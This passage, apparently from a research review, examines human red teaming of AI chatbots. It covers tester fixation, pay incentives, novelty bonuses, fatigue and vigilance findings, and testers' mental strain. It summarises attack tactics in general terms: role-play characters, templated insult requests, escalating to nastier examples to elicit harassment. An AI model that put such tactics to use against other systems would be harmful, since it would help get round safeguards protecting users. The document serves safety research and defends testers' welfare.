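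If the organiser pays $1 per success, a tester earns $12 an hour using the known approach and 75 cents an hour exploring. The organiser would have to add a bonus of $18.75 for each new type of failure to make the two pay equally. Even unpaid testers may prefer an hour of successes to an hour of refusals. Automated attackers that learn from their successes can also narrow their search. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) investigates this problem.

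Fixation means continuing with a known approach when others would find more. Not all repetition is fixation, since developers often need several examples to see how far a weakness extends. The DEF CON judges sent back reports with only one example for this reason. Failures also tend to occur close together. ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the basis of a widely used exam for software testers, lists as a general principle that a few components usually contain most of the defects. A tester who has just found a failure may therefore be right to keep looking nearby. To call this fixation, an organiser would have to know what the tester would have found by switching approaches, and cannot learn that from the tester's own record.

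### The water-jar experiments

The psychologist Abraham Luchins published the classic demonstration of fixation in 1942. People have to measure out an amount of water using three unmarked jars. If the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100, the solution is to fill the second jar, then pour from it to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). After several problems with the same solution, people get one where the jars hold 23, 49 and 3 units and the target is 20. The same method still works, but filling the first jar and pouring off three units is much simpler (23 − 3 = 20). People who have practised the long method often keep using it, while most people who have not practised it see the short one.

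Luchins said that the amount of practice made no difference beyond the first problem, but gave no systematic evidence for this. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested the claim by randomly assigning 81 students to solve between 0 and 40 practice problems. All the students then got five more problems. Either method could solve the first two and the last two, but only the short method could solve the third.

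| Practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used short method on both of the first two | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the one that needed the short method | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Used short method on both of the last two | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

The percentages imply groups of only 9 to 21 students, so small differences between the groups mean little. But the overall decline is large, and it contradicts Luchins.

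Practice also made the students faster. Those who did one practice problem spent 32 seconds on it, while those who did 40 spent 18 seconds on their last. Nearly everyone solved the first two test problems by one method or the other. Someone who looked only at speed and correct answers on those problems would have concluded that practice had no downside. In the same way, a rising success rate can hide a falling discovery rate.

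On problems that both methods solve, the long method takes only a little more time. Crooks and McNeil had also asked the students to work as fast as they could without losing accuracy, and someone in a hurry may sensibly reuse a method that works. The problem that needed the short method is better evidence of fixation, because the long method gave a wrong answer there and more than half of the students with the most practice still failed to find the right answer.

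Tiredness or boredom may have contributed, since these students had already worked through 40 problems, but it is unlikely to explain everything. In the group with ten practice problems, use of the short method rose from 0% to 60% immediately after the problem that required it, with no rest. Seeing the old method fail apparently made people look for another. A tester whose favourite approach keeps working doesn't have that reason to look for a new one.

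Warnings about the Einstellung effect have had mixed results. According to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022), more than half of Luchins's subjects found the short solution after being warned not to be blind. But a later Luchins paper, quoted in Psychology Software Tools' notes on the experiment, describes most attempts to prevent or weaken the effect as ineffective. Both can be true if a warning helps only some people. Organisers can easily remind testers to try something else, but a reminder probably won't be enough.

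The water-jar task has exactly one alternative method, which is easy to see once someone looks for it, whereas a tester doing red teaming has countless alternatives, most of which fail. The students had also practised only one method, because the researchers gave them problems that required it, so more practice always meant more repetition of that method. A tester who has worked with a model for a week may have learned several approaches.

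Research on brainstorming is more encouraging about long sessions. Kellogg Insight's *Keep Brainstorming* describes studies in which Brian Lucas and Loran Nordgren found that people wrongly expect their creativity to decline over time. The more strongly people believed this, the fewer creative ideas they produced. A tester who stops after an hour because they feel out of ideas may therefore be stopping too early. However, people in a brainstorming session know they are supposed to produce new ideas, and they are not repeatedly rewarded for the same one. A tester with a reliable attack can keep being rewarded for it, so they are more like the water-jar students.

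### The pesticide paradox

The pesticide paradox, which Boris Beizer stated in a 1990 textbook on software testing, is mainly about tests becoming less effective, not testers growing stale. According to the excerpt in textarcana's *Boris Beizer on why test suites wear out* (2011), every method of preventing or finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs" that the method cannot deal with. Beizer added that collections of tests wear out because programmers hear about their bugs and change their habits, so they make fewer of the mistakes that the tests catch. Better feedback makes the tests wear out sooner.

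ISTQB gives a simpler version without the programmers, in which tests become less effective at finding new defects as people repeat them. It recommends changing the tests and their data, or writing new ones. It makes an exception for automated regression tests, which are meant to be repeated because they check whether a change to a program has broken something that used to work. An AI developer has the same reason to rerun old attacks on each new version of a model.

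Suppose a tester sends the same 50 prompts to an unchanged model every day. The model's replies vary at random, so new findings may not dwindle at once, but they eventually will, even if the tester could easily think of 50 other prompts. This is a form of depletion, because the list runs out of failures it can reveal. Fixes by the developer make it run out sooner. Beizer's argument doesn't cover whether people who know a model stop thinking of new prompts.

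According to the ISTQB syllabus, independent testers are likely to recognise different kinds of failure from developers because they have different backgrounds and biases. But the syllabus adds that independence cannot replace familiarity, since developers efficiently find many defects in their own code. These claims are accepted wisdom in the profession, not experimental results. If they hold for AI models, insiders and outsiders would find different failures, and an organiser who relied on only one group could miss some.

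### Templates and pay in 2022

A large early collection of attacks on AI models contains plenty of repetition, and pay may explain much of it. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) gathered 38,961 attacks by 324 American crowdworkers on models built by the AI company Anthropic. The models are long out of date, so the success rates are only of historical interest, but workers would probably respond to pay the same way today.

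Before each conversation, the worker wrote a short description of the planned attack. The conversation usually lasted one to four turns, and at each turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. The worker then rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Each task consisted of five conversations, typically on five different topics, and workers could do as many tasks as they liked.

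About 50 people produced around 80% of the attacks, roughly 620 each, while everyone else averaged fewer than 30. A collection like this largely reflects the habits of a few dozen people. Ganguli and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate how good each worker was at drawing out harmful replies, and found large differences.

Some workers wrote one request for an insult and submitted it repeatedly, changing only the target group and the letter the insult should start with. Most of the workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and earned $7.50 to $9.50 per task, or $15 to $19 an hour if they completed two tasks an hour. A worker who used such a template to finish in half the time would double that hourly wage. Ganguli and colleagues attribute the templates to this incentive and regard the attacks as low-quality data.

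Testers may reuse a template because it earns them money, even though they know other approaches exist, or because they are fixated, so that other approaches don't come to mind or seem less promising than they are. Both produce the same record of near-identical attacks, so telling them apart requires changing the pay. If testers stop repeating attacks once repeats earn nothing, they were responding to the pay. If they continue, they are either fixated or have no better ideas. The contest participant who scored 63 successes with one template may also have been making a sensible choice under the rules.

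The workers also missed some weaknesses. Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, got harmful replies by asking a model to play a malevolent character, a type of attack missing from the crowd's data. Ganguli and colleagues also found no attacks involving computer code, although the models were trained partly on code. Fixation could explain these gaps, but so could a lack of relevant knowledge. The instructions did not mention code, and someone who doesn't know that a chatbot can program has no reason to test whether it will write harmful programs. Because the workers did not know which model they were attacking, we can learn little from these data about how familiarity with one model affects the variety of a person's attacks.

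### Paying for novelty

If pay causes much of the repetition, paying testers to find new kinds of failure might reduce it. Dominik Rehse, Sebastian Valet and Johannes Walter tested this in two experiments, in April and July 2025, after publicly registering their hypotheses and planned analyses. Walter's doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (2026), reports the results.

The researchers recruited 1,075 people through the online research platform Prolific. Each person had three chats with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small model from 2023, and tried to make it produce harassing text. They chose this model because its safeguards were weak enough for many people to succeed. An automated moderation tool from OpenAI scored every reply for harassment from 0 to 1. The researchers also scored each reply's novelty from 0 to 1, based on how much its meaning differed from the most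 similar earlier reply that anyone in the same experimental group had obtained. They ignored earlier replies in the same chat, so testers could refine an idea without lowering their novelty scores.

Some participants, chosen at random, saw only the harassment score and earned a bonus based on the most harassing reply in each chat. The others saw the harassment and novelty scores and earned a bonus based on the product of the two, called novelty-weighted harassment. A reply with 0.8 for harassment and 0.3 for novelty scores 0.24, while a milder but more unusual reply with 0.5 and 0.6 scores 0.30.

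Multiplying the bonus by a novelty score below one lowers it, and people who earn less may try less hard. The second experiment therefore calculated the bonus with a novelty score between 1 and 2, so that the novelty group earned at least as much for the same harassment. This also weakened the incentive to be original. Raising novelty from 0.35 to 0.70 doubled the bonus in the first experiment, but would have raised it by only 26% in the second if the new scale simply added one to the old score.

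To compare the groups, the researchers found the highest novelty-weighted harassment score among the replies in each chat, then averaged these scores across each person's chats. They used the 0-to-1 novelty scale throughout.

| Average score | First experiment, harassment bonus | First experiment, novelty bonus | Second experiment, harassment bonus | Second experiment, novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
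| Novelty-weighted harassment | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| Harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.241 | 0.187 |
| Novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.358 |

People with the novelty bonus scored 22% lower on novelty-weighted harassment in the first experiment and 18% lower in the second, although the researchers had predicted higher scores. Harassment fell by 28% and 22%, while novelty stayed almost the same.

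Walter describes both falls in novelty-weighted harassment as statistically significant, but the two-sided *p*-values are 0.050 and 0.074, so each is weak evidence alone. One-sided tests give 0.025 and 0.037, but the researchers had registered a prediction in the opposite direction. The result is more convincing because it occurred twice, and the fall in harassment is clearer, with two-sided *p*-values of 0.005 and 0.016. However, the gap had nearly closed by the final 5% of replies in the second experiment, where the averages were 0.110 with the harassment bonus and 0.104 with the novelty bonus. The data give good reason to doubt that the novelty bonus helps, and somewhat weaker reason to think it does harm.

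Lower effort is probably not the main reason harassment was lower in the novelty group. In the first experiment, that group wrote fewer messages per chat (8.5 against 9.3). In the second, where it could earn more, the two groups wrote about the same number (9.5 and 9.7), and harassment was still lower.

The novelty bonus made the testers' own messages slightly more varied. The messages' average distance from the centre of their group, in a numerical map of meaning, rose from 0.921 to 0.924 in the first experiment and from 0.924 to 0.925 in the second. Both increases are statistically significant but smaller than half a percent. However, the number of different tactics per chat, as classified by a language model, fell from 3.2 to 2.8 in the first experiment and from 3.2 to 3.0 in the second.

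The way novelty was scored may be part of the problem. The score measured the subject of a reply and varied little with the tester's tactic, so a tester could earn the bonus by applying an old tactic to a new subject. Judges who group failures by the fix they need might count all the results as one type. A novelty bonus can encourage testers to find new types of failure only if finding them raises the score.

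Walter suggests that pursuing two goals at once overloaded the testers. The evidence for this is that the same tactic usually produced less harassment in the novelty group. In the first experiment, for example, role-play chats averaged 0.44 for harassment in the novelty group and 0.52 in the other. But the testers may also have moved on to unusual subjects on which the model was less likely to produce harassment. The feedback gave them little help, because a low novelty score showed that others had already tried something similar but didn't suggest what to try instead.

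The novelty group looks better when harmless replies are excluded. The researchers repeated the comparison for both experiments using only replies that scored at least 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75 for harassment. Novelty was significantly higher with the novelty bonus in seven of the eight comparisons. At the 0.50 threshold, it was 0.425 against 0.406 in the first experiment and 0.419 against 0.403 in the second. Novelty-weighted harassment was significantly higher at the three lowest thresholds in the first experiment, but only at the highest in the second. Walter concludes that novelty bonuses can work once organisers exclude harmless replies.

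That conclusion goes beyond the data, because the bonus itself affected which replies passed the threshold. Suppose two testers get replies scoring 0.8 and 0.3 for harassment, and a novelty bonus distracts the second tester, whose score drops to 0.05. With a threshold of 0.10, the average of the replies that pass rises from 0.55 to 0.80, though neither tester has improved. The analysis also included every reply above the threshold, so testers who produced more of them had more weight in the result. To find out whether a threshold helps, researchers would have to tell testers about it in advance and pay them accordingly.

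The testers' ability mattered more than the novelty bonus. When the researchers split the participants at the median of their bonus earnings, the upper half accounted for nearly all the novelty-weighted harassment. Earnings depended on the scores, so some gap was inevitable, but it did not have to be this large. The novelty bonus did not raise the novelty-weighted total in either half.

None of this tests whether familiarity narrows the search. The researchers did not vary how well people knew the model. The median participant finished in 34 minutes in the first experiment and 37 in the second, after writing fewer than 30 messages, which leaves little time for habits to form. Professional testers might also respond differently, and a robust model would give them fewer successes to repeat. A direct test could borrow from the water-jar design. All testers would spend the same time with the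 same model, but some would practise a single reliable approach and others several. The researchers would pay everyone equally for new failure types and count how many each group found.

### What could widen the search

The simplest change is to pay testers by the hour instead of by volume. This gives them no reason to fill in templates, though it does not reward exploration either. Organisers who want to add a novelty bonus could pay a fixed amount for each new type of failure, once judges confirm that it is serious enough to count. Testers would then not have to balance two scores in every message. The threshold analysis makes this worth trying but does not show that it would work.

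Unlike the novelty score, assigning testers to different areas shows them where to look. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) warn that testers with open-ended instructions may drift towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, and that rewarding easy finds can make this worse. At Google DeepMind, they had 225 people hold 8,360 conversations with a chatbot and paid them for their time. A program generated instructions for each conversation, which gave the tester a randomly chosen rule to make the chatbot break, a kind of use to imitate and a degree of aggressiveness. For rules about hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also specified a demographic group. Testers chose their own topic within these limits.

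The instructions clearly affected what people tested. Weidinger and colleagues sorted samples of these conversations into 20 themes, along with conversations from Anthropic's 2022 data and an earlier DEF CON event. The most common themes in their own sample were gender stereotypes, racial bias and medicine, all of which the instructions had covered. They also report, based on a map of the conversations, that theirs were less clustered than the others, but the three largest themes made up 56% of their sample, compared with 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. The models and testers differed too, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the instructions. Assigning areas is a good way to direct testers to particular subjects, but a broad search requires a list that covers a wide range of them.

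Another option is to give testers new ideas. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which a tester describes an imaginary user and an AI system rewrites the tester's prompts to suit that person. Eleven industry practitioners tried it while thinking aloud. The suggestions led them to attacks they would not have thought of alone, even when they did not follow the suggestions closely. However, participants who wrote their imaginary user in the first person were more reluctant to escalate to harmful content. The study is too small to show how many more failures such a tool would find, and an organiser might get some of the same benefit by bringing in new people.

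There is more evidence that training raises testers' success rate than that it raises their discovery rate. In the 2020 chatbot study, better instructions modestly raised the odds of an unsafe reply. Walter recommends teaching testers which tactics work, because participants relied heavily on using hostile language themselves, while less common, indirect tactics were associated with more harassing replies. Part of that difference may be misleading, because the highest-scoring tactic was asking for more examples or nastier ones, which people would mostly do after the model had started to comply. If everyone on a team learns the same few effective tactics, their success rate may rise while they all find the same failures. Organisers could avoid this by teaching different tactics to different testers, just as they assign them different areas.

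## How does fatigue affect producing and recognising failures?

Nobody appears to have measured whether tired testers discover fewer new types of AI failure than rested ones. The closest evidence comes from studies of people who watch for rare signals, such as radar operators and doctors who read X-rays. In laboratory experiments, participants usually report fewer signals within half an hour, often because they become more reluctant to report doubtful ones. But the performance of breast-screening experts who set their own pace declines little or not at all over an hour or more of reading. Red teaming resembles both kinds of work in some ways.

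### Two jobs that fatigue could affect

A tester has to invent an attempt that makes the model fail, then recognise the failure in the output. The discovery rate is the number of attempts per hour, multiplied by the chance that an attempt produces a new failure type, multiplied by the chance that the tester recognises it. If fatigue lowered each of these three factors by 10%, the discovery rate would fall by about 27% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73). The tester's reports alone would not show which factors had fallen.

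A record of every output lets a rested reviewer check whether a tired tester is producing fewer failures or recognising fewer of them. Suppose a tester makes 20 attempts in the first hour and 20 in the sixth, and reports four failures from the first hour but two from the sixth. The reviewer then reads all 40 outputs in random order, without knowing which hour each came from. If the reviewer finds five failures from each hour, the tester was producing as many failures in the sixth hour but noticing fewer of them. If the reviewer finds five from the first hour and two from the sixth, the tester was producing fewer. That second result could also occur because the tester had fewer new failures left to find, so attributing it to fatigue would require a comparison with a fresh tester.

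Most of the relevant research concerns recognition. In vigilance experiments, people watch for occasional signals over a long period. The researchers supply the signals, so these experiments can't show whether tired testers run out of ideas.

### Sensitivity and response threshold

Signal detection theory describes how people decide whether they have seen something. Suppose every output gives the reviewer an impression of how bad it is, expressed as a number. Harmless outputs average 0 and failures average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, so some harmless outputs look worse than some failures. The distance between the two averages, here 2, is the reviewer's sensitivity. The response threshold is the number above which the reviewer reports a failure.

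With a threshold of 1, the reviewer reports 84% of the failures and 16% of the harmless outputs (false alarms). The table shows three ways the share of failures reported could then drop to 69%.

| | Sensitivity | Threshold | Failures reported | Harmless outputs reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2.0 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| Reviewer becomes more reluctant to report | 2.0 | 1.5 | 69% | 7% |
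| Reviewer becomes worse at telling failures from harmless outputs | 1.5 | 1.0 | 69% | 16% |
| Reviewer stops reading 18% of the outputs | 2.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 13% |

The number of correctly reported failures alone does not show whether a reviewer's threshold has risen or their sensitivity has dropped. False alarms help distinguish the two, since they fall by more than half when the threshold rises but stay the same when sensitivity drops. The difference matters to an organiser because a reviewer with a high threshold can still see the problems, and might report them if told to include doubtful cases. Giving the same instruction to a reviewer who has lost sensitivity would bring in more failures, but also many more false alarms.

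### Mackworth's clock and what followed

Vigilance research began when British radar observers in the Second World War missed more and more submarines as their watches went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why, and he published his first results in 1948. *Vigilance* (See, 2014) describes his test, in which people watched a pointer move 0.3 inches around a blank clock face every second for two hours and pressed a key whenever it jumped 0.6 inches. They caught far fewer double jumps in the second half-hour than in the first, and slightly fewer after that.

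This vigilance decrement is one of the most consistent findings in the field. According to See, it is typically complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15 minutes. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that Mackworth could reduce or eliminate the decline with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance. Urging people to pay special attention made no difference.

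Researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether observers lose sensitivity or raise their thresholds. In 1995, Judi See and colleagues combined 42 studies that had measured sensitivity in a total of 138 experimental conditions. For each condition, they calculated how much sensitivity fell from the beginning of the session to the end, and divided that by a measure of the random variation in the scores. The average result was 0.73 and the median 0.55, and sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions. They concluded that observers do become worse at telling signals from non-signals in many kinds of task.

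Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many vigilance tasks are so easy that observers make almost no false alarms, which can make a rise in the threshold look like a loss of sensitivity. Suppose sensitivity is 4 and the threshold rises from 3 to 3.5. The observer's detection rate falls from 84% to 69%, as in the table above, but expected false alarms per 1,000 non-signals fall only from about 1.3 to 0.2. An experimenter may well see one false alarm in each half of the session, so that only detections seem to have changed, and conclude that sensitivity fell. The researchers tested their argument by adding non-signals that were easy to mistake for signals. When they compared only signals and these lookalikes, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared and the rise in the threshold remained.

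Other researchers have disputed Thomson's conclusion. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 2021 experiment in which McCarley and Yamani found lower sensitivity, higher thresholds and more lapses of attention together. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) favour the threshold explanation in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*. A rising threshold is the safer expectation because it occurs in nearly every kind of vigilance task, while a loss of sensitivity depends more on the task.

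Speed is one reason for that difference. Early reviews found that sensitivity fell mainly when events came at least 24 times a minute and observers had to compare each one with a remembered standard. A reviewer who checks model outputs against a policy also relies on a remembered standard, but reads fewer than 24 outputs a minute. The slower pace may not help, however. In the 1995 analysis, a slower pace was associated with a smaller loss of sensitivity when people compared sights or sounds with a remembered standard, but not when they compared letters, digits or other symbols, which are more like text.

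### Why rare failures are easy to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they are not tired. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with a simulated baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that people missed targets four times as often when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did.

Part of the explanation may be that a high threshold makes sense when there is little to find. Someone who wants to make as few errors as possible should report an output only if it is more likely to be a failure than not. If *s* is the sensitivity and there are *k* harmless outputs for every failure, the best threshold is

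*s*/2 + ln(*k*)/*s*

With a sensitivity of 2 and equal numbers of failures and harmless outputs, the formula gives the threshold of 1 used above. With nine harmless outputs for every failure, it gives 2.1. A fully alert reviewer using that threshold makes the fewest possible errors overall but reports only 46% of the failures. The formula treats a missed failure and a false alarm as equally bad. If missing a failure is nine times as bad, the best threshold returns to 1. A developer who cares much more about misses should tell reviewers, because they may otherwise settle on a threshold that suits the wrong goal.

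This could also explain some of the decline in vigilance experiments. *The vigilance decrement* describes Craig's analysis of 30 studies, in which he found that observers at first expect too many signals, then adjust how often they report one to be closer to the actual number. To the experimenter this looks like failing attention, but the observers may just have learned how few signals there are.

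The effect of time can also depend on how rare targets are. Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues (2014), in *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*, cite a baggage experiment in which untrained observers missed more targets as the session went on when 2% of bags contained a target, but not when targets were common. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

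People tend to overlook rare kinds of target while finding common ones, which matters even more for the discovery rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items in luggage. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer of model outputs might likewise keep catching a familiar type of failure but miss one that would have counted as a discovery.

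Airports try to keep screeners alert by adding images of fake weapons to scans of real bags. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea with 102 students who looked for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. Only 10% of the ordinary trials contained a T. When the researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained one, and pointed it out afterwards, the students also found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. False alarms stayed very rare.

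An organiser could plant known failures among the outputs a reviewer reads, which would also show whether the reviewer's detection rate drops over a session. But when Becker and colleagues had people look for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. Eye tracking suggested that the extra trials drew people's eyes towards things that looked like the planted target but did not make them search more thoroughly. Planted failures may therefore help reviewers find more duplicates of known types without helping them find new ones. Planting a wide variety of failures would reduce this problem, but organisers can only plant types that have already been discovered.

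### Experts reading mammograms

The largest real-world test of these ideas comes from the English breast-screening programme, where two experts examine every woman's mammograms. If both read a batch in the same order and tire towards the end, the last women get two tired readers. Having the second expert read in the opposite order would give those women at least one fresh reader. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomised trial of this approach with 360 readers at 46 centres and 1,194,147 women.

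Reading order made no detectable difference. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. They also disagreed with each other about equally often in both groups.

This result shows that changing the order doesn't help, but it doesn't establish that individual readers stay equally good throughout a batch. The researchers therefore ran an unplanned analysis of how the first reader's results changed with position in the batch. The odds of detecting a cancer were almost the same for the fortieth case as for the first (odds ratio 0.987, 95% confidence interval 0.929 to 1.048), while the share of women the reader wanted to recall for further tests fell from 6.4% to 4.6%. So readers raised fewer false alarms later in the batch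 without missing noticeably more cancers.

A batch of 40 cases takes only 20 to 30 minutes, but many readers went through several batches without stopping. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) used the trial's records to follow these readers for up to 200 cases, which took most of them more than two hours. The researchers counted cancers that the readers had missed but that caused symptoms within three years, and treated any gap of at least 20 minutes between decisions as a break. They found no significant fall in detection. The recall rate dropped from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the two-hundredth case, and the average time per case dropped from 74 seconds to 55.

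Detection may still have declined modestly, even though the study found no significant fall. For every five further cases, the odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 (confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, that compounds to a fall of about 8% in the odds, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. A collapse like the one in Mackworth's experiment is therefore very unlikely.

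The readers also decided when to stop, and they could take a break when tired, which restarted the count. The researchers found the same pattern when they looked only at sessions of a given minimum length, so it isn't simply the result of mixing fast readers who work for a long time with slow readers who don't. But the long sessions are still the ones that readers felt able to continue. They show that experts do well when they choose to keep going, but experts might do worse if they were required to read for two hours.

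Rest partly reversed the fall in the recall rate. Readers recalled about 5% of women at the start of a working day and 4.7% after a break of at least 20 minutes, then became more selective again. If model reviewers behave the same way, they will report more suspected failures after a break, though many of the extra reports may be false alarms.

In Norway, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, did find a small decline. They analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists and adjusted for the time of day and the day of the week:

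| Position in batch | Cancers detected by the reader | Healthy women correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88.6% | 94.8% |
| 60 | 87.7% | 95.2% |
| 150 | 85.9% | 95.9% |
| 300 | 82.4% | 96.8% |

The first column overstates the share of cancers the readers caught, because it includes only cancers that at least one of the two readers flagged. Taken at face value, these percentages correspond to a signal detection sensitivity of about 2.83 at position 10, 2.82 at position 150 and 2.78 at position 300. (Medical researchers use "sensitivity" for the share of cancers detected.) The radiologists remained almost equally good at telling cancers from healthy tissue, but their thresholds rose. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also favour a rising threshold as the explanation for both countries' results. The Norwegian readers missed some cancers because of the higher threshold, whereas the English readers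 may have been recalling so many doubtful cases that they could drop some and miss few cancers.

Experts get worse during some artificial tests. In a 2014 review, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reanalysed six studies in which readers read sets of images, a large share of them abnormal. Over 100 chest CT scans, the share of abnormal scans that readers detected fell by 41 percentage points, and over 100 chest X-rays it fell by eight. Over 27 mammograms, it rose by 15. The CT scans scrolled past at a fixed speed, so readers could not slow down for a difficult one. Most of the studies showed the cases in only a few different orders, so some of the change may reflect harder cases at the end.

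The difficulty of each item may matter too. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI* describes a training study in which accuracy tended to worsen when readers read more than 50 breast MRI scans in one batch. Each scan contains more images than a mammogram, which could tire readers sooner. If so, a reviewer might manage fewer long conversations than short replies in one sitting.

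### When reporting takes work

A mammogram reader records a decision in seconds, but writing up a model failure or a food safety violation can take much longer. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020), Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel found that food inspectors cited fewer violations the more time they had already spent on inspections that day. They also cited fewer when an inspection could keep them at work past their usual finishing time.

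The effect of finishing time suggests that tiredness is not the whole explanation, since an inspector who expects to finish late has a reason to overlook a minor violation even when not tired. In signal detection terms, that inspector has a higher threshold for reporting violations. The first finding is harder to interpret, because inspectors who have been working all day may notice less, care less or both.

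Late in the day, testers also have a reason to leave doubtful failures unreported if each report needs a transcript, a rating and an explanation. Organisers could let them flag an output with one click and write it up the next morning. Whether this would raise the discovery rate is unknown, but it would at least record failures that testers noticed but did not want to write up.

### How red teaming compares

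In classic vigilance tasks, signals are faint and brief, come without warning and do not depend on what the observer does. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image stays in view until the expert chooses to move on. A model's output also stays in view, and a tester decides when to make the next attempt and usually knows what kind of failure to expect from it. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think lasting signals and control over pace help to explain why mammogram readers did so well. They cite a study in which 22 airport baggage screeners controlled the timing and showed little sign of a decline until the workload became high.

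Model failures can also be common in red teaming. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 South Koreans who had attended universities outside Seoul tried to make chatbots produce stereotypes about people like them. They made 82 attempts in 45-minute sessions and judged 52 (63%) successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful, so they were not watching for rare signals.

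Afterwards they rated the work on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding a task feels. Their average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, were 8.4 for effort, 7.0 for mental demand and 5.75 for frustration. Grier et al. (2003) note that vigilance tasks, which researchers once considered dull but undemanding, also get high scores on this questionnaire. High scores for both kinds of work don't establish that red teaming causes the decline in performance seen in vigilance tasks.

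The high workload ratings show that the task took effort, but not whether performance changed during the session. Participants filled in the questionnaire only once, at the end, and the study does not compare their early and late performance. Two participants described feeling drained, but 14 of the 20 said that 45 minutes was too short, and participants seem to have improved after their first success.

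Reviewing the outputs of a robust model is closer to a vigilance task. In the 2026 contest described earlier, the most robust model failed in about 1 of every 200 attempts, which makes failures rarer than cancers in the English screening trial. At that rate, someone who reads 20 outputs an hour would come across about one failure every ten hours. If the outputs are long, the failure may be a single sentence in several pages of good advice. A reviewer who did not write the prompts also lacks the tester's sense of where to look.

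Attention can drift even when the material is realistic. In a study by Donald and Donald, described by See, 42 security-camera operators watched 90 minutes of video from diamond-processing plants, looking for four kinds of behaviour. About 23% lost concentration during the first half-hour, 60% during the second and 50% during the third. Unlike these operators, whose video kept running while they were distracted, a reviewer can scroll back up a transcript.

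Even active testers may do some passive watching. A tester who tries to get medical misinformation from a model will check the medical claims, but may not notice that the same answer reveals private data. Unexpected failures like this are especially likely to be new types. If fatigue makes people read only for what they expect, it could lower the discovery rate while leaving the success rate unchanged. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by having rested reviewers look for unreported failures in outputs from early and late in testers' sessions.

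This suggests that a fixed half-hour limit, based on Mackworth's results, would be hard to justify for people who write their own attempts and take breaks when they like. Breaks or short shifts are easier to justify when people review long queues of mostly harmless outputs, especially if they can't control the pace.

### Strain over weeks

A night's sleep may cure ordinary tiredness but not the effects of spending weeks on violent or hateful material. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) attributes the hazard partly to the tester's active role. Content moderators review harmful material that others have made, whereas red teamers imagine what a malicious person would want, play that person and help to create the result. Some red teamers have reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts, constant watchfulness and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. They have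 also reported moral injury, which is distress at having done, witnessed or failed to prevent something that violates one's own morals.

Knowing that nobody real is being hurt may not fully protect red teamers from stress. Pendse and colleagues describe a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a computer-generated learner. Participants showed physical signs of stress even though they knew the learner was not real. They still reacted, but less strongly, when they communicated with the learner only by text. Evidence from red teamers consists largely of interviews and press accounts, which show that some people suffer but not how many. Workers in Anthropic's 2022 study generally felt positive about the task.

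Pendse and colleagues look for safeguards in four professions that each share part of the red teamer's job. Actors play malicious people, therapists have to come to terms with their own part in possible harm, conflict photographers document terrible things, and content moderators see them repeatedly. They argue that employers must protect testers rather than leave them to cope alone. Confidentiality rules can make coping harder by preventing testers from talking about their work, and testers who are not regular employees may lack health benefits. OpenAI already mentions mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent in its guidance on external red teaming.

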